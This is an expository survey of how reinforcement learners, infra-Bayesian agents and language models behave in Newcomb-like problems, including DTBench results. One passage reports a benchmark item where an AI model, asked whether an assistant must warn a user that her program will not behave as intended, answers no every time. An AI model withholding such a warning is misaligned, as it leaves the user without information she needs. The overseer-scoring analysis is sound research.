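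But mixing policies doesn't make one-boxing stable. When Mandal tests whether another policy would do better, the environment stays as the current policy made it. Two-boxing would then earn 5 + 10p instead of 5 + 5p, whichever policy the learner had drawn. So any mixture that includes some one-boxing fails the test.

### Adjusting the policy directly

Many learners use policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy in whatever direction seems to increase average reward. One might expect these methods to learn one-boxing, since they work on the policy itself and more one-boxing brings more reward. Bell and colleagues left open whether they do, but we can answer that for their version of Newcomb's problem.

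After each round, an ordinary policy-gradient learner makes the act it took more or less likely, depending on the reward r. The adjustment to p is proportional to r/p after one-boxing and to −r/(1 − p) after two-boxing. Dividing by the act's probability corrects for how often the learner takes it. One-boxing happens with probability p and earns 10p on average, and two-boxing happens with probability 1 − p and earns 5 + 10p. The average adjustment is therefore proportional to

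p × 10p/p − (1 − p) × (5 + 10p)/(1 − p) = 10p − (5 + 10p) = −5.

So the learner one-boxes less and less. But the policy's average reward is 5 + 5p, which has a slope of +5. The reason for the difference becomes clear if we write this reward as V = p × Q₁ + (1 − p) × Q₂, where Q₁ = 10p is the average reward for one-boxing and Q₂ = 5 + 10p is the average reward for two-boxing. By the product rule,

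dV/dp = (Q₁ − Q₂) + (p × dQ₁/dp + (1 − p) × dQ₂/dp) = −5 + 10 = +5.

The −5 is the effect of taking one box more often while the predictor's guesses stay the same. The ordinary update omits the +10, which is the effect of the policy on those guesses. Practical systems usually adjust an underlying parameter, such as θ in p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), instead of p itself. This multiplies both slopes by the same positive number, p × (1 − p), so they still have opposite signs. Many systems also subtract a typical reward from r to reduce noise, which doesn't change the average adjustment.

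*Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2025) derives the correct gradient for the general case. It adds one term to the ordinary gradient for how the policy changes the rewards, and another for how the policy changes which situations follow which acts. In Newcomb's problem, only the reward term matters, and it equals the missing 10. In the paper's experiments, an algorithm that includes both terms earned more reward on average than two algorithms designed to find stable policies.

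One of their examples is a bank that uses an algorithm to decide which applicants get loans. The share of applicants it approves affects how much money people have, and so the credit scores of later applicants. A policy tuned to today's scores earns less than one that accounts for this effect. But to calculate the extra terms, the bank needs a model of how its approvals change the scores. Records of loans and repayments under a single policy can't provide that model, just as a learner that keeps p fixed can't discover how the predictor would respond to a different p.

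Methods that score whole policies don't need such a model. In *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Huang (2025) estimate the gradient by comparing the total rewards of slightly different policies after the environment has responded to each. A learner that one-boxes with probability 0.5 earns 7.5 on average. With probability 0.6, it earns 8. The estimated slope is (8 − 7.5)/0.1 = +5, which has the right sign. Chen and Huang prove that their algorithm approaches the best policy if the environment responds smoothly, the learner visits every situation often enough, and a bonus for keeping the policy random is large compared with the environment's response.

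These comparisons can take a lot of data. Rewards in a single round vary from 0 to 15, so the learner would need about 1,000 rounds with each policy before the difference of 0.5 was twice its standard error. Comparing "always one-box" with "always two-box" would take only one round of each, because they earn exactly 10 and 5. But with 20 situations and two acts in each, there are over a million policies without any randomness. Bell and colleagues mention the possibility of training a system to predict a policy's average reward from its description. They think this could in principle avoid the problem, but don't know how practical it is.

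### When the predictor foresees the act

In most versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor predicts the act itself with some fixed accuracy. Bell and colleagues point out in a footnote that a learner then faces an ordinary problem, because the reward for each act no longer depends on the policy. Suppose the predictor is right with probability R whichever act the learner takes. With the same rewards, one-boxing earns 10R on average, and two-boxing earns 5R + 15(1 − R) = 15 − 10R. One-boxing earns more when R is above 0.75. At R = 0.9, one-boxing earns 9 and two-boxing earns 6, so a value-based learner that explores enough will learn to one-box. The ordinary policy-gradient update also has the right sign, since Q₁ and Q₂ don't change with p.

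*Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen, 2016) reports an early simulation that tested this. Two underwater robots that can't communicate must each decide whether to repair leaking oil wells. If both repair, each loses 2,000 points. If neither does, each loses 3,000. If only one does, it loses 4,000 and the other loses 1,000. Not repairing saves a robot 1,000 points if the other robot's choice stays the same, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

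In the Newcomb version, the other side matches the robot's choice with a fixed probability. Repairing is better if this probability is above 0.75, the same threshold as before, because the uncertain gain is again twice the sure one. Meyer and colleagues tested two ε-greedy learners over 10,000 rounds, averaging the results of 50 runs. One used a standard method called SARSA, and the other averaged the payoffs that had followed each act. Both learned not to repair when the matching probability was low and to repair when it was high. Near 0.75, the SARSA learner chose more or less at random.

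In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, where the other robot's choice didn't depend on the learner's, the same learners stopped repairing. They started repairing again when each received the sum of both robots' points, because an extra repair always adds 1,000 points to the sum. Meyer and colleagues concluded that unmodified reinforcement learning finds whatever maximises expected utility. Each act in their experiments had a fixed average payoff, and they didn't test a predictor that responds to the policy, so their results are compatible with those of Bell and colleagues.

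Suppose a predictor combines the two kinds, foreseeing the act perfectly in a fraction m of the rounds and knowing only the policy in the rest. One-boxing then earns 10m + (1 − m) × 10p on average, and two-boxing earns 5 + (1 − m) × 10p. The difference is 10m − 5, so the learner moves towards one-boxing if m is above one half. With the traditional prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, m only has to be above 0.001, or one round in a thousand.

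Bell and colleagues think that a predictor who knows only the policy is more realistic for AI. A program can use hard-to-predict numbers to choose its acts, so a predictor with only the source code can work out how likely each act is but not which one the program will choose. But computers usually generate these numbers from a starting value called a seed, and a predictor who also has the seed can work out the act. The same program would then learn to one-box against a predictor who has the seed and to two-box against one who doesn't.

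Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past*, argues that learning from experience leads to EDT. He considers an agent who follows the law of effect, a principle from psychology, and repeats acts that were followed by high rewards in similar problems. The proof is trivial, as he says. If the problems are similar enough, the average reward that has followed an act approaches the expected utility given that act, which is the quantity EDT maximises. Meyer and colleagues' learners were estimating this quantity, which is why they came to agree with EDT.

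Against a predictor who knows only the learner's policy, the result depends on which past problems count as similar. Suppose a learner has spent 1,000 rounds at p = 0.9 and 1,000 at p = 0.1. Two-boxing was better by 5 in both periods.

| | Rounds of one-boxing | Average reward | Rounds of two-boxing | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **p = 0.9** | 900 | 9 | 100 | 14 |
| **p = 0.1** | 100 | 1 | 900 | 6 |
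| **Both periods** | 1,000 | 8.2 | 1,000 | 6.8 |

Over the whole history, however, one-boxing has the higher average, because the learner mostly one-boxed while the predictor was expecting it to. A learner that pools all its experience would therefore favor one-boxing, while one that looks only at rounds with a similar policy would favor two-boxing. But if the pooling learner settled on one-boxing and kept exploring, most of its trials of two-boxing would now earn 15. It would switch to two-boxing once the average for that choice eventually rose above 10.

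### When an overseer assigns the rewards

So far, the learner's reward has been what it found in the boxes. In practice, a person or another program often decides how much reward an act deserves. In *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, Oesterheld (2019) studies agents that try to get the highest score from such an overseer. The idea comes from Christiano. In his indirect decision theory, an AI also chooses acts that someone would rate highly.

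The overseer in Oesterheld's model scores each act by its expected utility. The model therefore involves two decision theories, the one the overseer uses to calculate scores and the one the agent uses to pursue them. Either might be EDT or CDT. Whether the overseer's theory or the agent's determines the agent's behaviour depends on what the overseer sees before giving the score.

Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time, the prizes are the traditional ones, and the overseer sees how much money the agent has won. The score is then that amount, whichever theory the overseer accepts, so the agent's own theory determines its choice. An agent who follows EDT takes one box and an agent who follows CDT takes both, as they would without an overseer.

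If the overseer sees only which boxes the agent took, the scores depend on the overseer's own decision theory. An overseer who uses EDT scores each act by its average winnings, so one-boxing gets 900,000 points and two-boxing gets 101,000. An overseer who uses CDT assigns the same probability to the closed box having been full whichever act the agent took, so two-boxing gets 1,000 points more than one-boxing. Here the act causes the score, so an agent who follows CDT and an agent who follows EDT will both choose the act that the overseer's theory scores higher.

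| What the overseer sees | CDT agent, EDT overseer | EDT agent, CDT overseer |
|---|---|---|
| The money | Two boxes | One box |
| Only the act | One box | Two boxes |

This creates a problem for an overseer who accepts CDT and sees only the agent's act. If the agent has taken both boxes, she agrees with evidentialists that it probably got just $1,000, because CDT and EDT agree about what to believe after the choice and differ only about how to choose. But if she bases the scores on these beliefs, the agent will learn that one-boxing scores higher, and will one-box. To train it to two-box, which she considers rational, she has to give scores that she knows are poor estimates of what it achieved.

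Oesterheld's proof covers single decisions by an agent who already has a model of the world and follows CDT or EDT. It doesn't cover learning, but the result is easy to work out for a value-based learner whose overseer sees only the act. If the overseer always gives 10 points for one-boxing and 5 for two-boxing, each act has a fixed reward, and the learner will learn to one-box even if the predictor knows only its policy. If the overseer always gives 5 points more for two-boxing, the learner will learn to two-box. People who rate a language model's written answers to such problems are often in the same position as this overseer, because they see the model's choice but have no actual boxes to check.

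Oesterheld concludes that if designers want the overseer to settle questions of decision theory, she should give the score before she learns anything new about the world. However, a score based on less information is a less accurate guide to how well the agent did, and the agent may learn more slowly. If the overseer considers both the act and its results, the designers need to make sure that she and the agent use the same decision theory.

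## Learning algorithms designed for agents that can be predicted

Decision theories are usually rules for choosing, given a model of the world. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, thinks this approach is confused. In her view, a kind of model is meaningful only if we also explain how an agent could learn one. In Newcomb's problem, for example, the agent knows that the predictor is reliable. A real agent would have to learn this, perhaps by meeting the predictor many times, and by then it would also have noticed that one-boxing tends to bring in more money. Its model might therefore treat taking one box as a cause of the money being there, which is physically wrong but predicts the agent's rewards correctly.

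Kosoy made this objection in a comment on *Formalising decision theory is hard* (Finnveden 2019). Finnveden agrees with FDT's answers to the standard problems but thinks they are only a beginning. Labels such as "FDT" and "UDT" cover several attempts at a formal theory, which may not all imply the same choices. The problem of logical counterfactuals may have no natural solution, and an arbitrary one would cause trouble, because some versions of these theories require all the agents to know that they use similar enough algorithms. The standard problems also involve exact copies, or predictors whose aims everyone knows, but two civilisations trying to cooperate without contact might have only partly similar algorithms, unequal positions, and many more options than "cooperate" and "defect".

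Another reader, Chris Leong, defended the usual approach as a simplification. We can use calculus to find the volume of a sphere without believing that space is infinitely divisible, as calculus assumes. This is a fair reply when an agent could have learned the model somehow, but it is weaker for counterfactual mugging, where the agent has to know how the predictor's payments depend on what it would have done if the coin had landed the other way. Kosoy doesn't see how any agent could learn this from experience, though an agent that could commit itself before each toss could observe what follows each commitment. She also isn't convinced that every good agent has to solve this problem.

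Kosoy also says that any reinforcement learner that plays Newcomb's problem repeatedly will learn to one-box. This is true if the predictor foresees the act, but value-based learners take both boxes if the predictor knows only their policy. She later grants that this version is harder, because an agent can't easily discover that its rewards depend on its action probabilities.

Abram Demski, a researcher at MIRI, agreed that learning and choice belong together but doubted that this settles every case. He described a predictor that is much slower than the agent and learns from its past choices. An agent that cares about future rounds will one-box so that the predictor keeps expecting it to. But if it cares very little about the future, or if this is the last round, it will take both boxes. The predictor may predict this, and the agent then gets less than a predictable one-boxer would. Kosoy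 replied that an impatient agent is right to take both boxes, and that it would need experience to know that the predictor will be right in the first round. Demski suggested that the agent could practise on smaller problems while it thinks, and so learn to decide early, when a slow predictor can still follow its reasoning. Kosoy thought a learner could discover this too, as a rule such as "if I avoid expensive calculations and cooperate, the predictor will cooperate".

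### Planning for the worst case

Kosoy's proposal relies on incomplete models, which describe some features of the world and leave the rest open. She and Alexander Appel later developed the idea into a theory called infra-Bayesianism. An ordinary Bayesian agent gives each of its hypotheses a probability, and its predictions are sure to become reliable only if one of those hypotheses is true. But an agent can't have a complete model of a world that contains a predictor more complex than itself. An infra-Bayesian agent therefore has a set of probability distributions, and no probabilities for which of them is right. It chooses the policy π with the highest value of

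min E_μ(reward), where μ ranges over the set Ψ(π).

Ψ(π) is the set of distributions that the agent considers possible if it follows π. For each policy, the agent finds the distribution under which it does worst, then picks the policy whose worst case is best. Because this set can change with the policy, the agent can represent a predictor who reacts to its policy.

Kosoy illustrates incomplete models with a repeated version of XOR blackmail. Suppose termites cost $1,000,000 and strike in 1% of rounds. One incomplete model contains only this rate and leaves open when letters arrive. Under this model, an agent that never pays loses $10,000 a round on average. Another model contains only the rule that nobody who pays has termites. The agent never sees an exception, but the rule doesn't guarantee that a letter will come, and without one the agent may lose $1,000,000. The worst case is much better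 under the model with the rate, so the agent learns not to pay.

The agent also needs a way to learn from observations without abandoning good plans. Suppose an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others, each either black or yellow, in unknown proportions. A woman draws one ball. If it is yellow, she wins $1. If not, she learns only that it isn't yellow, and wins $1 if she correctly guesses whether it is red or black. Before the draw, her best worst-case plan is to bet on black, which wins with 60 of the 90 balls whatever the proportions. A plan to bet on red might win with only 30, if none are yellow. But once she learns that the ball isn't yellow, ordinary updating on each distribution gives red a probability of at least 1/3, while black could have a probability of 0, so she would switch to red to get the better worst case.

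The infra-Bayesian update prevents this switch. For each distribution, the agent takes the expected reward from the outcomes it has ruled out and adds it as a constant to the value of the remaining outcomes. Distributions with few black balls have many yellow ones, so they receive a large constant. A bet on black keeps its worst-case value of 2/3, and a bet on red keeps 1/3. But the woman's bet then depends on the prize for a yellow ball that she knows she didn't draw. If yellow had paid nothing, she would have bet on red. Like UDT, this update preserves reflective stability by giving up the irrelevance of impossible outcomes.

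In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) describe a first working implementation. They tested it on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly pulls one of several levers and receives a reward. When the agent's set contained a single distribution, it made exactly the same choices as an ordinary Bayesian agent.

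In one test, arm 1 paid 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. These probabilities could change every round, perhaps to the agent's disadvantage. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled arm 2 because its lowest possible probability of paying was higher. At worst, it averaged 0.3 less per round than the better arm would have paid, while an agent that always pulls arm 1 can average 0.5 less. But the Bayesian agents in this comparison were certain of one extreme pair of probabilities. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also have chosen arm 2.

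Their version of Newcomb's problem has $1 in the open box and either $10 or nothing in the closed one, and the predictor reads the agent's policy. If the predictor's accuracy is α and the agent one-boxes with probability p, it predicts one-boxing with probability q = (2α − 1)p + 1 − α. The agent wins 10q + 1 − p dollars on average, and this increases with p when α is above 0.55. At an accuracy of 0.9, always one-boxing earns an average of $9 and always two-boxing earns $2. The infra-Bayesian agent found the best policy at each accuracy they tested.

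However, Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. Worst-case reasoning made no difference, because any agent that compared policies with the same formula would have one-boxed. They claim their agent outperforms classical decision theories, but they report no simulations of CDT or EDT agents, and they accept EDT also recommends one-boxing here.

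In the most informative test, the agent chose between two arms without knowing which was better. One gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In risky worlds, the better arm was also a trap that could make the agent lose 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent had ordinary probabilities for which arm was better, but none for whether the world was risky. Regret here is how much lower the agent's expected score is than that of the best policy for the actual world.

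| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

Worst-case planning protected the agent from a badly mistaken prior, but it led to high regret when the world was safe. That regret was 39.6, which is what an agent would lose by pulling the worse arm 99 times. Thompson sampling barely helped the Bayesian agent with the mistaken prior, and that agent's median regret was still 595.2.

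These problems have few outcomes and the situation doesn't change, so an act never affects which choices come later. Aryal and colleagues haven't yet extended the method to long plans or large sets of hypotheses. Designers have to decide which uncertainties to assign probabilities and which to handle by assuming the worst case, and the results in the table depend on that decision. If they included every imaginable world, all policies might have the same worst case, and the agent would have no reason to prefer one. Designers have also settled much of the decision theory in advance by having the agent compare whole policies and keep counting outcomes it has ruled out.

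### Testing hypotheses that promise rewards

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) starts with a choice that seems to defeat expected utility. A safe option pays 0.5. A risky option pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the safe option in this same problem, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the agent never randomises and can work out every logical consequence of what it knows. Then it cannot both know what it will choose and choose the better option. If it knows it will choose the safe option, the risky one is worth 1 and is therefore better, and if it knows it will choose the risky option, that option is worth 0 and the safe one is better.

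They solve this by defining rationality for an agent with limited computing power that faces a long series of problems. In each round, the agent chooses an option and estimates the reward it will get. It also considers a collection of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward between 0 and 1. In the long run, the agent's estimates must not exceed its rewards on average. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, the agent must keep testing it by choosing the option it recommends. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the total shortfall in those tests, the sum of promises minus rewards, grows without limit.

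These requirements are enough to solve the puzzle. The hypothesis "choose the safe option and expect 0.5" is always accurate, so the agent can reject it only a finite number of times. After that, the agent's estimates must be at least 0.5, and so must its average reward. The risky option pays 0 whenever the agent takes it, so the agent must choose the safe option almost every time.

An auction can produce such an agent. Each hypothesis recommends an action, promises a reward for it, and bids the lower of that promise and its budget. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the winning bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and collects the actual reward. For example, a hypothesis with a budget of 0.6 that promises 0.9 can bid only 0.6, and if it wins and the reward is 0.2, its budget falls to 0.2. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance,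 so even one with a bad record eventually gets another test. The total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, which keeps the agent from overestimating its rewards in the long run.

Comparing the average rewards of different policies wouldn't work as well. Suppose the agent is offered several numbers each round and receives the one it picks. It could test "pick the largest" mostly when all the numbers are small and a worse policy mostly when some are large, which would give the worse policy the higher average. Promises avoid this problem because "pick the largest" can promise exactly the largest number offered in each round.

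Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the agent can easily identify an option that gives a reward of at least L whenever the agent takes it, the agent's average reward will be at least L in the long run. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, one-boxing pays $1,000,000 whenever the agent does it, so the agent learns to one-box. The agent also learns to value a bet on a distant binary digit of π at 0.5 if it can't predict such digits better than chance. The agent needs only slightly more computation than the hypotheses do.

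Oesterheld and colleagues say that their agents generally choose as EDT recommends. This is because their theory assigns no reward to acts the agent didn't take. Learning algorithms often aim instead to minimise regret, meaning how much more the agent would have earned from the best available act, which compares acts as CDT does. Suppose an agent one-boxes with probability p, one-boxing pays 1/4 + p/2, and two-boxing pays p/4 more. Always one-boxing earns 0.75 and always two-boxing earns 0.25. But the average regret is p²/4, which is 0.25 for the one-boxer and zero for the two-boxer, so an agent that minimised regret would always two-box and earn the least possible.

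In this version, the guarantee helps only if one-boxing reliably yields a high reward when the agent tries it. An agent that never randomises has p = 1 whenever it one-boxes, and gets 0.75. But an agent that one-boxes at random with probability 0.1 gets only 0.3 when it does so, so its tests would count against a hypothesis that recommends one-boxing and promises 0.75.

The designer also has to decide when a round begins. Suppose an agent of this kind faces XOR blackmail repeatedly, and each round starts when a letter arrives. Paying always costs $1,000, so by the theorem the agent's losses can't average more than $1,000 per letter. Refusing costs $1,000,000, so the agent must pay almost every time. Kosoy's learner refuses because its rounds begin before the letter. The disagreement over when a round begins is the same as the one over whom to include when we average the winnings of people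 who would pay and people who would refuse.

The theory predicts much less about what happens when two such agents play each other. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, an agent can guarantee itself 0 by defecting. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two of their agents can come arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives each agent more than the minimum it can guarantee itself. They could both cooperate and get 1 each, but they could also settle on a pattern that gives one 1.45 and the other 0.1.

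In their proof, the agents choose the agreed pattern most of the time and coordinate their tests. When one agent tests defection, the other defects too, so the agent gets 0 where a hypothesis had predicted 2. This shows that even agents that care only about the current round can cooperate, but not that separately designed agents would learn to cooperate. We don't yet know whether play settles into the equilibria that game theorists study, or whether the theory can improve real systems. A designer must still choose the hypotheses, the allowances and the timing of tests, and the guarantees don't cover how long learning will take.

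### Agents that predict themselves

AIXI has beliefs about its environment but treats its own actions as coming from outside that environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes a version of AIXI whose hypotheses are about whole universes that include the agent itself. This agent predicts its next action in the same way as its next observation. Its own actions can therefore give it evidence about what other agents will do.

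Suppose such an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier. It gives a probability of 0.8 to universes in which the other player runs the same program and makes the same choice, and 0.2 to universes in which the other player tosses a coin. If it supposes that it cooperates, the probability that the other player cooperates is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, so its expected payoff is 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8. If it supposes that it defects, that probability is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so its expected payoff is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. The agent therefore cooperates, as EDT recommends, and the paper presents this as the rational way to choose for an agent that is part of its world.

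The agent can expect the other player to resemble it without being told, because its prior favours universes with short descriptions, and a universe is shorter to describe if its inhabitants share a program. Two unrelated programs of 1,000 bits each take about 2,000 bits to describe, but two copies of one program take little more than 1,000. The paper proves that with such a prior, the agent always treats its own policy as carrying some information about its environment. The amount of information depends on the programming language used to measure description length, which the designer has to choose.

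The agent's predictions become accurate if its prior gives some weight to the true universe, a condition called a grain of truth. This condition is hard to satisfy when several such agents interact. If we add one agent's policy to another's list of hypotheses, the second agent's best policy may change, and the new policy may be missing from the first agent's list. The paper proves that there is a way of predicting that avoids this regress, because its hypotheses include universes whose inhabitants predict the same way. The construction is idealised and is not a practical algorithm.

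The paper also proves that agents with a grain of truth approach what it calls a subjective embedded equilibrium. Each agent's policy is then close to the best one given its beliefs, including those about how the other agents' acts vary with its own. Those beliefs can still be wrong about acts it never takes. For example, if two agents always cooperate, they don't find out what would happen if one of them defected, so the prior may still determine what they expect from defection. The paper defines a stricter equilibrium based on how similar the agents actually are, but the agents approach it only under further conditions.

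A CDT agent could make the same predictions about itself and still defect, so self-prediction doesn't require EDT. The designer introduces EDT by having the agent choose the act that would be the best news.

### Environments that simulate the agent

In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues propose a way to test learners against this kind of prediction. Rewards in their "extended environments" can depend on what the agent would do in situations it isn't in. The environment determines this by running a copy of the agent.

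In an example called Tempting Button, the agent sees a button in 25% of turns, and gets 1 for pushing it and −1 for not pushing it. In the other 75%, the agent's action doesn't matter. Instead, the environment shows a copy of the agent a button, and gives the agent −1 if the copy pushes it and 1 if the copy doesn't. An agent that always pushes averages 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 per turn, and one that never pushes averages 0.5. As in counterfactual mugging, an agent following the best policy accepts a loss in some cases to do better in others.

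Alexander and colleagues ran four standard learners for 100,000 turns, with five random seeds each. DQN is a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, and A2C and PPO adjust the policy directly.

| Learner | Average reward per turn |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | −0.449 |
| DQN | −0.467 |
| A2C | −0.498 |
| PPO | −0.242 |

All four did worse than an agent that pushed at random, which would average zero. They could learn that pushing gave a reward of 1 and not pushing gave −1, but nothing connected their rewards on other turns with what they would do if shown a button. PPO's better score doesn't necessarily mean that it learned this connection, since an agent that pushed the button about three quarters of the time would score the same.

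Alexander and colleagues also tried a modification called the "reality check". A modified agent examines its history, and if it finds an action that it wouldn't have taken, it repeats its first action from then on. The real agent never finds such an action, so its behaviour in ordinary environments stays the same. But the modification can change what a simulated copy does. For example, one extended environment rewards the agent for acting as it would have if all its past rewards had been zero. The copy receives the agent's real actions with the rewards set to zero, soon finds an action it wouldn't have taken, and starts repeating its first action. The agent then only has to learn to do the same.

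They combined a standard task called CartPole with this environment and another that rewards the agent for acting as if it learned half as fast. In experiments repeated with ten random seeds, the reality check significantly improved the scores of both DQN and PPO over 10,000 episodes. But the designers had made the agents' copies easier to predict, and the agents hadn't learned to think about being simulated. The reality check wouldn't help with Tempting Button, because the copy's history there contains only actions that the agent really took.

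Alexander and colleagues say that one-boxing is clearly the best strategy when Newcomb's problem is set up as an extended environment. This follows because the environment has access to the agent's program from the start and the score is everything that program earns, so the benchmark evaluates policies rather than single acts.

Alexander and colleagues also extend Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence to cover these environments. Like the original, the new score depends on the choice of programming language. They think that the reality check would probably raise an intelligent agent's score if the language were natural enough, but that someone could contrive a language in which the check lowers it.

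## How language models decide, and how training changes it

A language model, such as Claude or ChatGPT, first learns to predict a vast amount of human writing and then learns from rewards for good answers. That writing includes decades of argument about one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, whereas Q-learning and similar methods start with no information about the problem. A language model can therefore explain a decision theory, endorse it and act on it, and it may do any one of these without the others. Researchers have tried to measure all three, mostly by asking models questions and sometimes by having them play games.

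### DTBench and the Conceptual Reasoning Index

The main test is DTBench (Decision Theory Benchmark). A team at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built it from 537 multiple-choice questions, most of them written by Caspar Oesterheld. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, 407 are capability questions, which have objectively correct answers, and 130 are attitude questions, which don't. For a game against a copy, a capability question might ask what CDT recommends, while an attitude question would ask what the model itself would do.

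Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gets 98% of the capability questions right, compared with 40% for random guessing. That is close to the highest score they think possible, so these questions can no longer distinguish the best models. But a high score doesn't show which theory a model favours. David Lewis, for example, knew that EDT recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem, but he argued for taking both.

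The capability questions also count for 20% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which Cooper and colleagues designed to measure how well models reason when no experiment or proof can settle the question. Another 20% comes from ACCoRD, a consistency test. For example, a model fails a check if it gives "A and B" a higher probability than A. The remaining 60% comes from LMCA, in which models rate 1,461 arguments against 560 short texts on subjects such as philosophy, decision theory and AI risk. A model's LMCA score is the correlation between its ratings and those of human experts, according to Epoch AI.

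Because the experts' ratings are noisy, Cooper and colleagues expect even an ideal model to score only about 85 on LMCA. The highest achievable score on the whole index is therefore about 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 led with 73.6. So the best models have nearly mastered working out what CDT and EDT recommend, but they are still some way from judging arguments as well as experts do. An AI that had to choose a decision theory on people's behalf, as in Christiano's proposal, would need the ability to judge arguments more.

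The attitude questions are harder to interpret. The benchmark labels each answer as agreeing with EDT, CDT, both or neither, but some questions also test other things. A comment on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.7, gives an example. Alice asks an AI assistant whether her machine-learning program will behave as she wants, and the assistant notices that the program will produce an agent that acts more in line with CDT than with EDT. When asked whether the assistant must warn her, Opus 4.7 said no all four times. DTBench counts this as the CDT answer, but someone who favours EDT could easily think that the assistant has no such duty.

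Cooper, who checked DTBench's answers, went through the 33 questions on which Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with EDT. Sixteen had a problem of this kind, so nearly half of the apparent disagreement with EDT may not be about decision theory. Cooper thinks EDT and FDT recommend the same answer on 13 of the other 17. On one of those 13, which resembles the smoking lesion case, Opus 4.7 chose the equivalent of not smoking, although FDT and EDT with the tickle defence both recommend smoking.

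DTBench therefore gives little evidence about whether a model favours EDT or FDT, and a score "for EDT" is best read as a score against CDT. Its developers may add questions about updatelessness, but they consider EDT and CDT better defined than FDT. When asked directly which decision theory is correct, models often answer FDT. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, researchers asked Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol this question 100 times each, and both chose FDT every time.

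### Why more capable models favour CDT less

Models that do better on the capability questions also tend to reject CDT more often on the attitude questions. On DTBench, the correlation was 0.97 among Anthropic's models, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship, and about 0.55 among OpenAI's. This means that capability accounts for about 94% of the variation in attitudes among Anthropic's models and 30% among OpenAI's. Across all companies, the correlation was 0.8, and leaving out Anthropic only reduced it to 0.78.

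Two of Anthropic's system cards, the reports that companies publish on new models' abilities and risks, repeat the finding. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, quote the Claude Opus 4.7 card, which links greater capability to attitudes "more favorable to EDT". DTBench's developers say the decision theory section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 shows the same pattern. The Opus 4.7 evaluation also used DTBench, so it confirms the pattern but doesn't test whether other questions would produce it.

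Being better at working out which answer fits EDT doesn't fully explain why more capable models favour it more. DTBench's developers tested this explanation by grouping capability and attitude questions about the same scenario. If all models leaned equally towards EDT and differed only in how well they could work out its answer, a model's understanding of a scenario should predict its attitude there, and its general ability should add nothing to the prediction. But general ability still helped to predict the attitude.

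Some readers of these results suspect that the training data explains them. Much of the writing in favour of one-boxing comes from LessWrong, and Anthropic may train its models on more of it, or on more text influenced by it, than other companies do. If other companies then train their models on Claude's answers, the preference for one-boxing could spread to those models. Training in which several copies of a model work together might also encourage one-boxing, by rewarding cooperation with copies. Models' answers may also reflect what the user seems to favour, since FDT is obscure and someone who brings it up probably likes it.

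One reader had models answer philosophical questions with and without an instruction to ignore what most philosophers think and consider their own position. Claude Fable 5 took both boxes without the instruction and one box with it. This suggests that its first answer was partly deference to the consensus. But the model might also have taken the instruction as a hint that an unorthodox answer was welcome, so we can't assume that the second answer is its real view.

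Models' rejection of CDT does not show that they are getting closer to the truth. The capability questions test knowledge of what each theory recommends, which supporters of CDT and EDT agree about, so answering them all correctly shows no special ability to tell which theory is right. Among Anthropic's flagship models, attitudes also correlate with release date at 0.97, just as they do with capability. Anything else that changed steadily from one model to the next, such as the training data, would fit the figures equally well.

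Unlike the models, human experts lean towards two-boxing. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, an essay from June 2025, cites a 2020 survey in which 73% of decision theorists favoured two-boxing and 20% favoured one-boxing. Among philosophers in general, 39% favoured two-boxing and 31% one-boxing. But in a 2013 survey of LessWrong users, 63% favoured one-boxing and 7% two-boxing. If expertise were enough to settle the matter, decision theorists would be at least as good a guide as the models. A capable model could give better evidence for EDT by producing a new argument that people can check.

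### Polls and a thesis

The 2025 essay asked nine models, "Would you one-box or two-box in Newcomb's problem?" All nine chose one box, although Mistral Small at first declined and chose only when told it had to. The models came from seven developers, and none could search the web. Some of their explanations sounded like EDT and others more like FDT, but none mentioned FDT by name. The essay asked each model only once and left open whether a different wording would change the results. Some early trials also suggested that models cooperate with a twin less readily than they take one box, although the two problems have the same structure.

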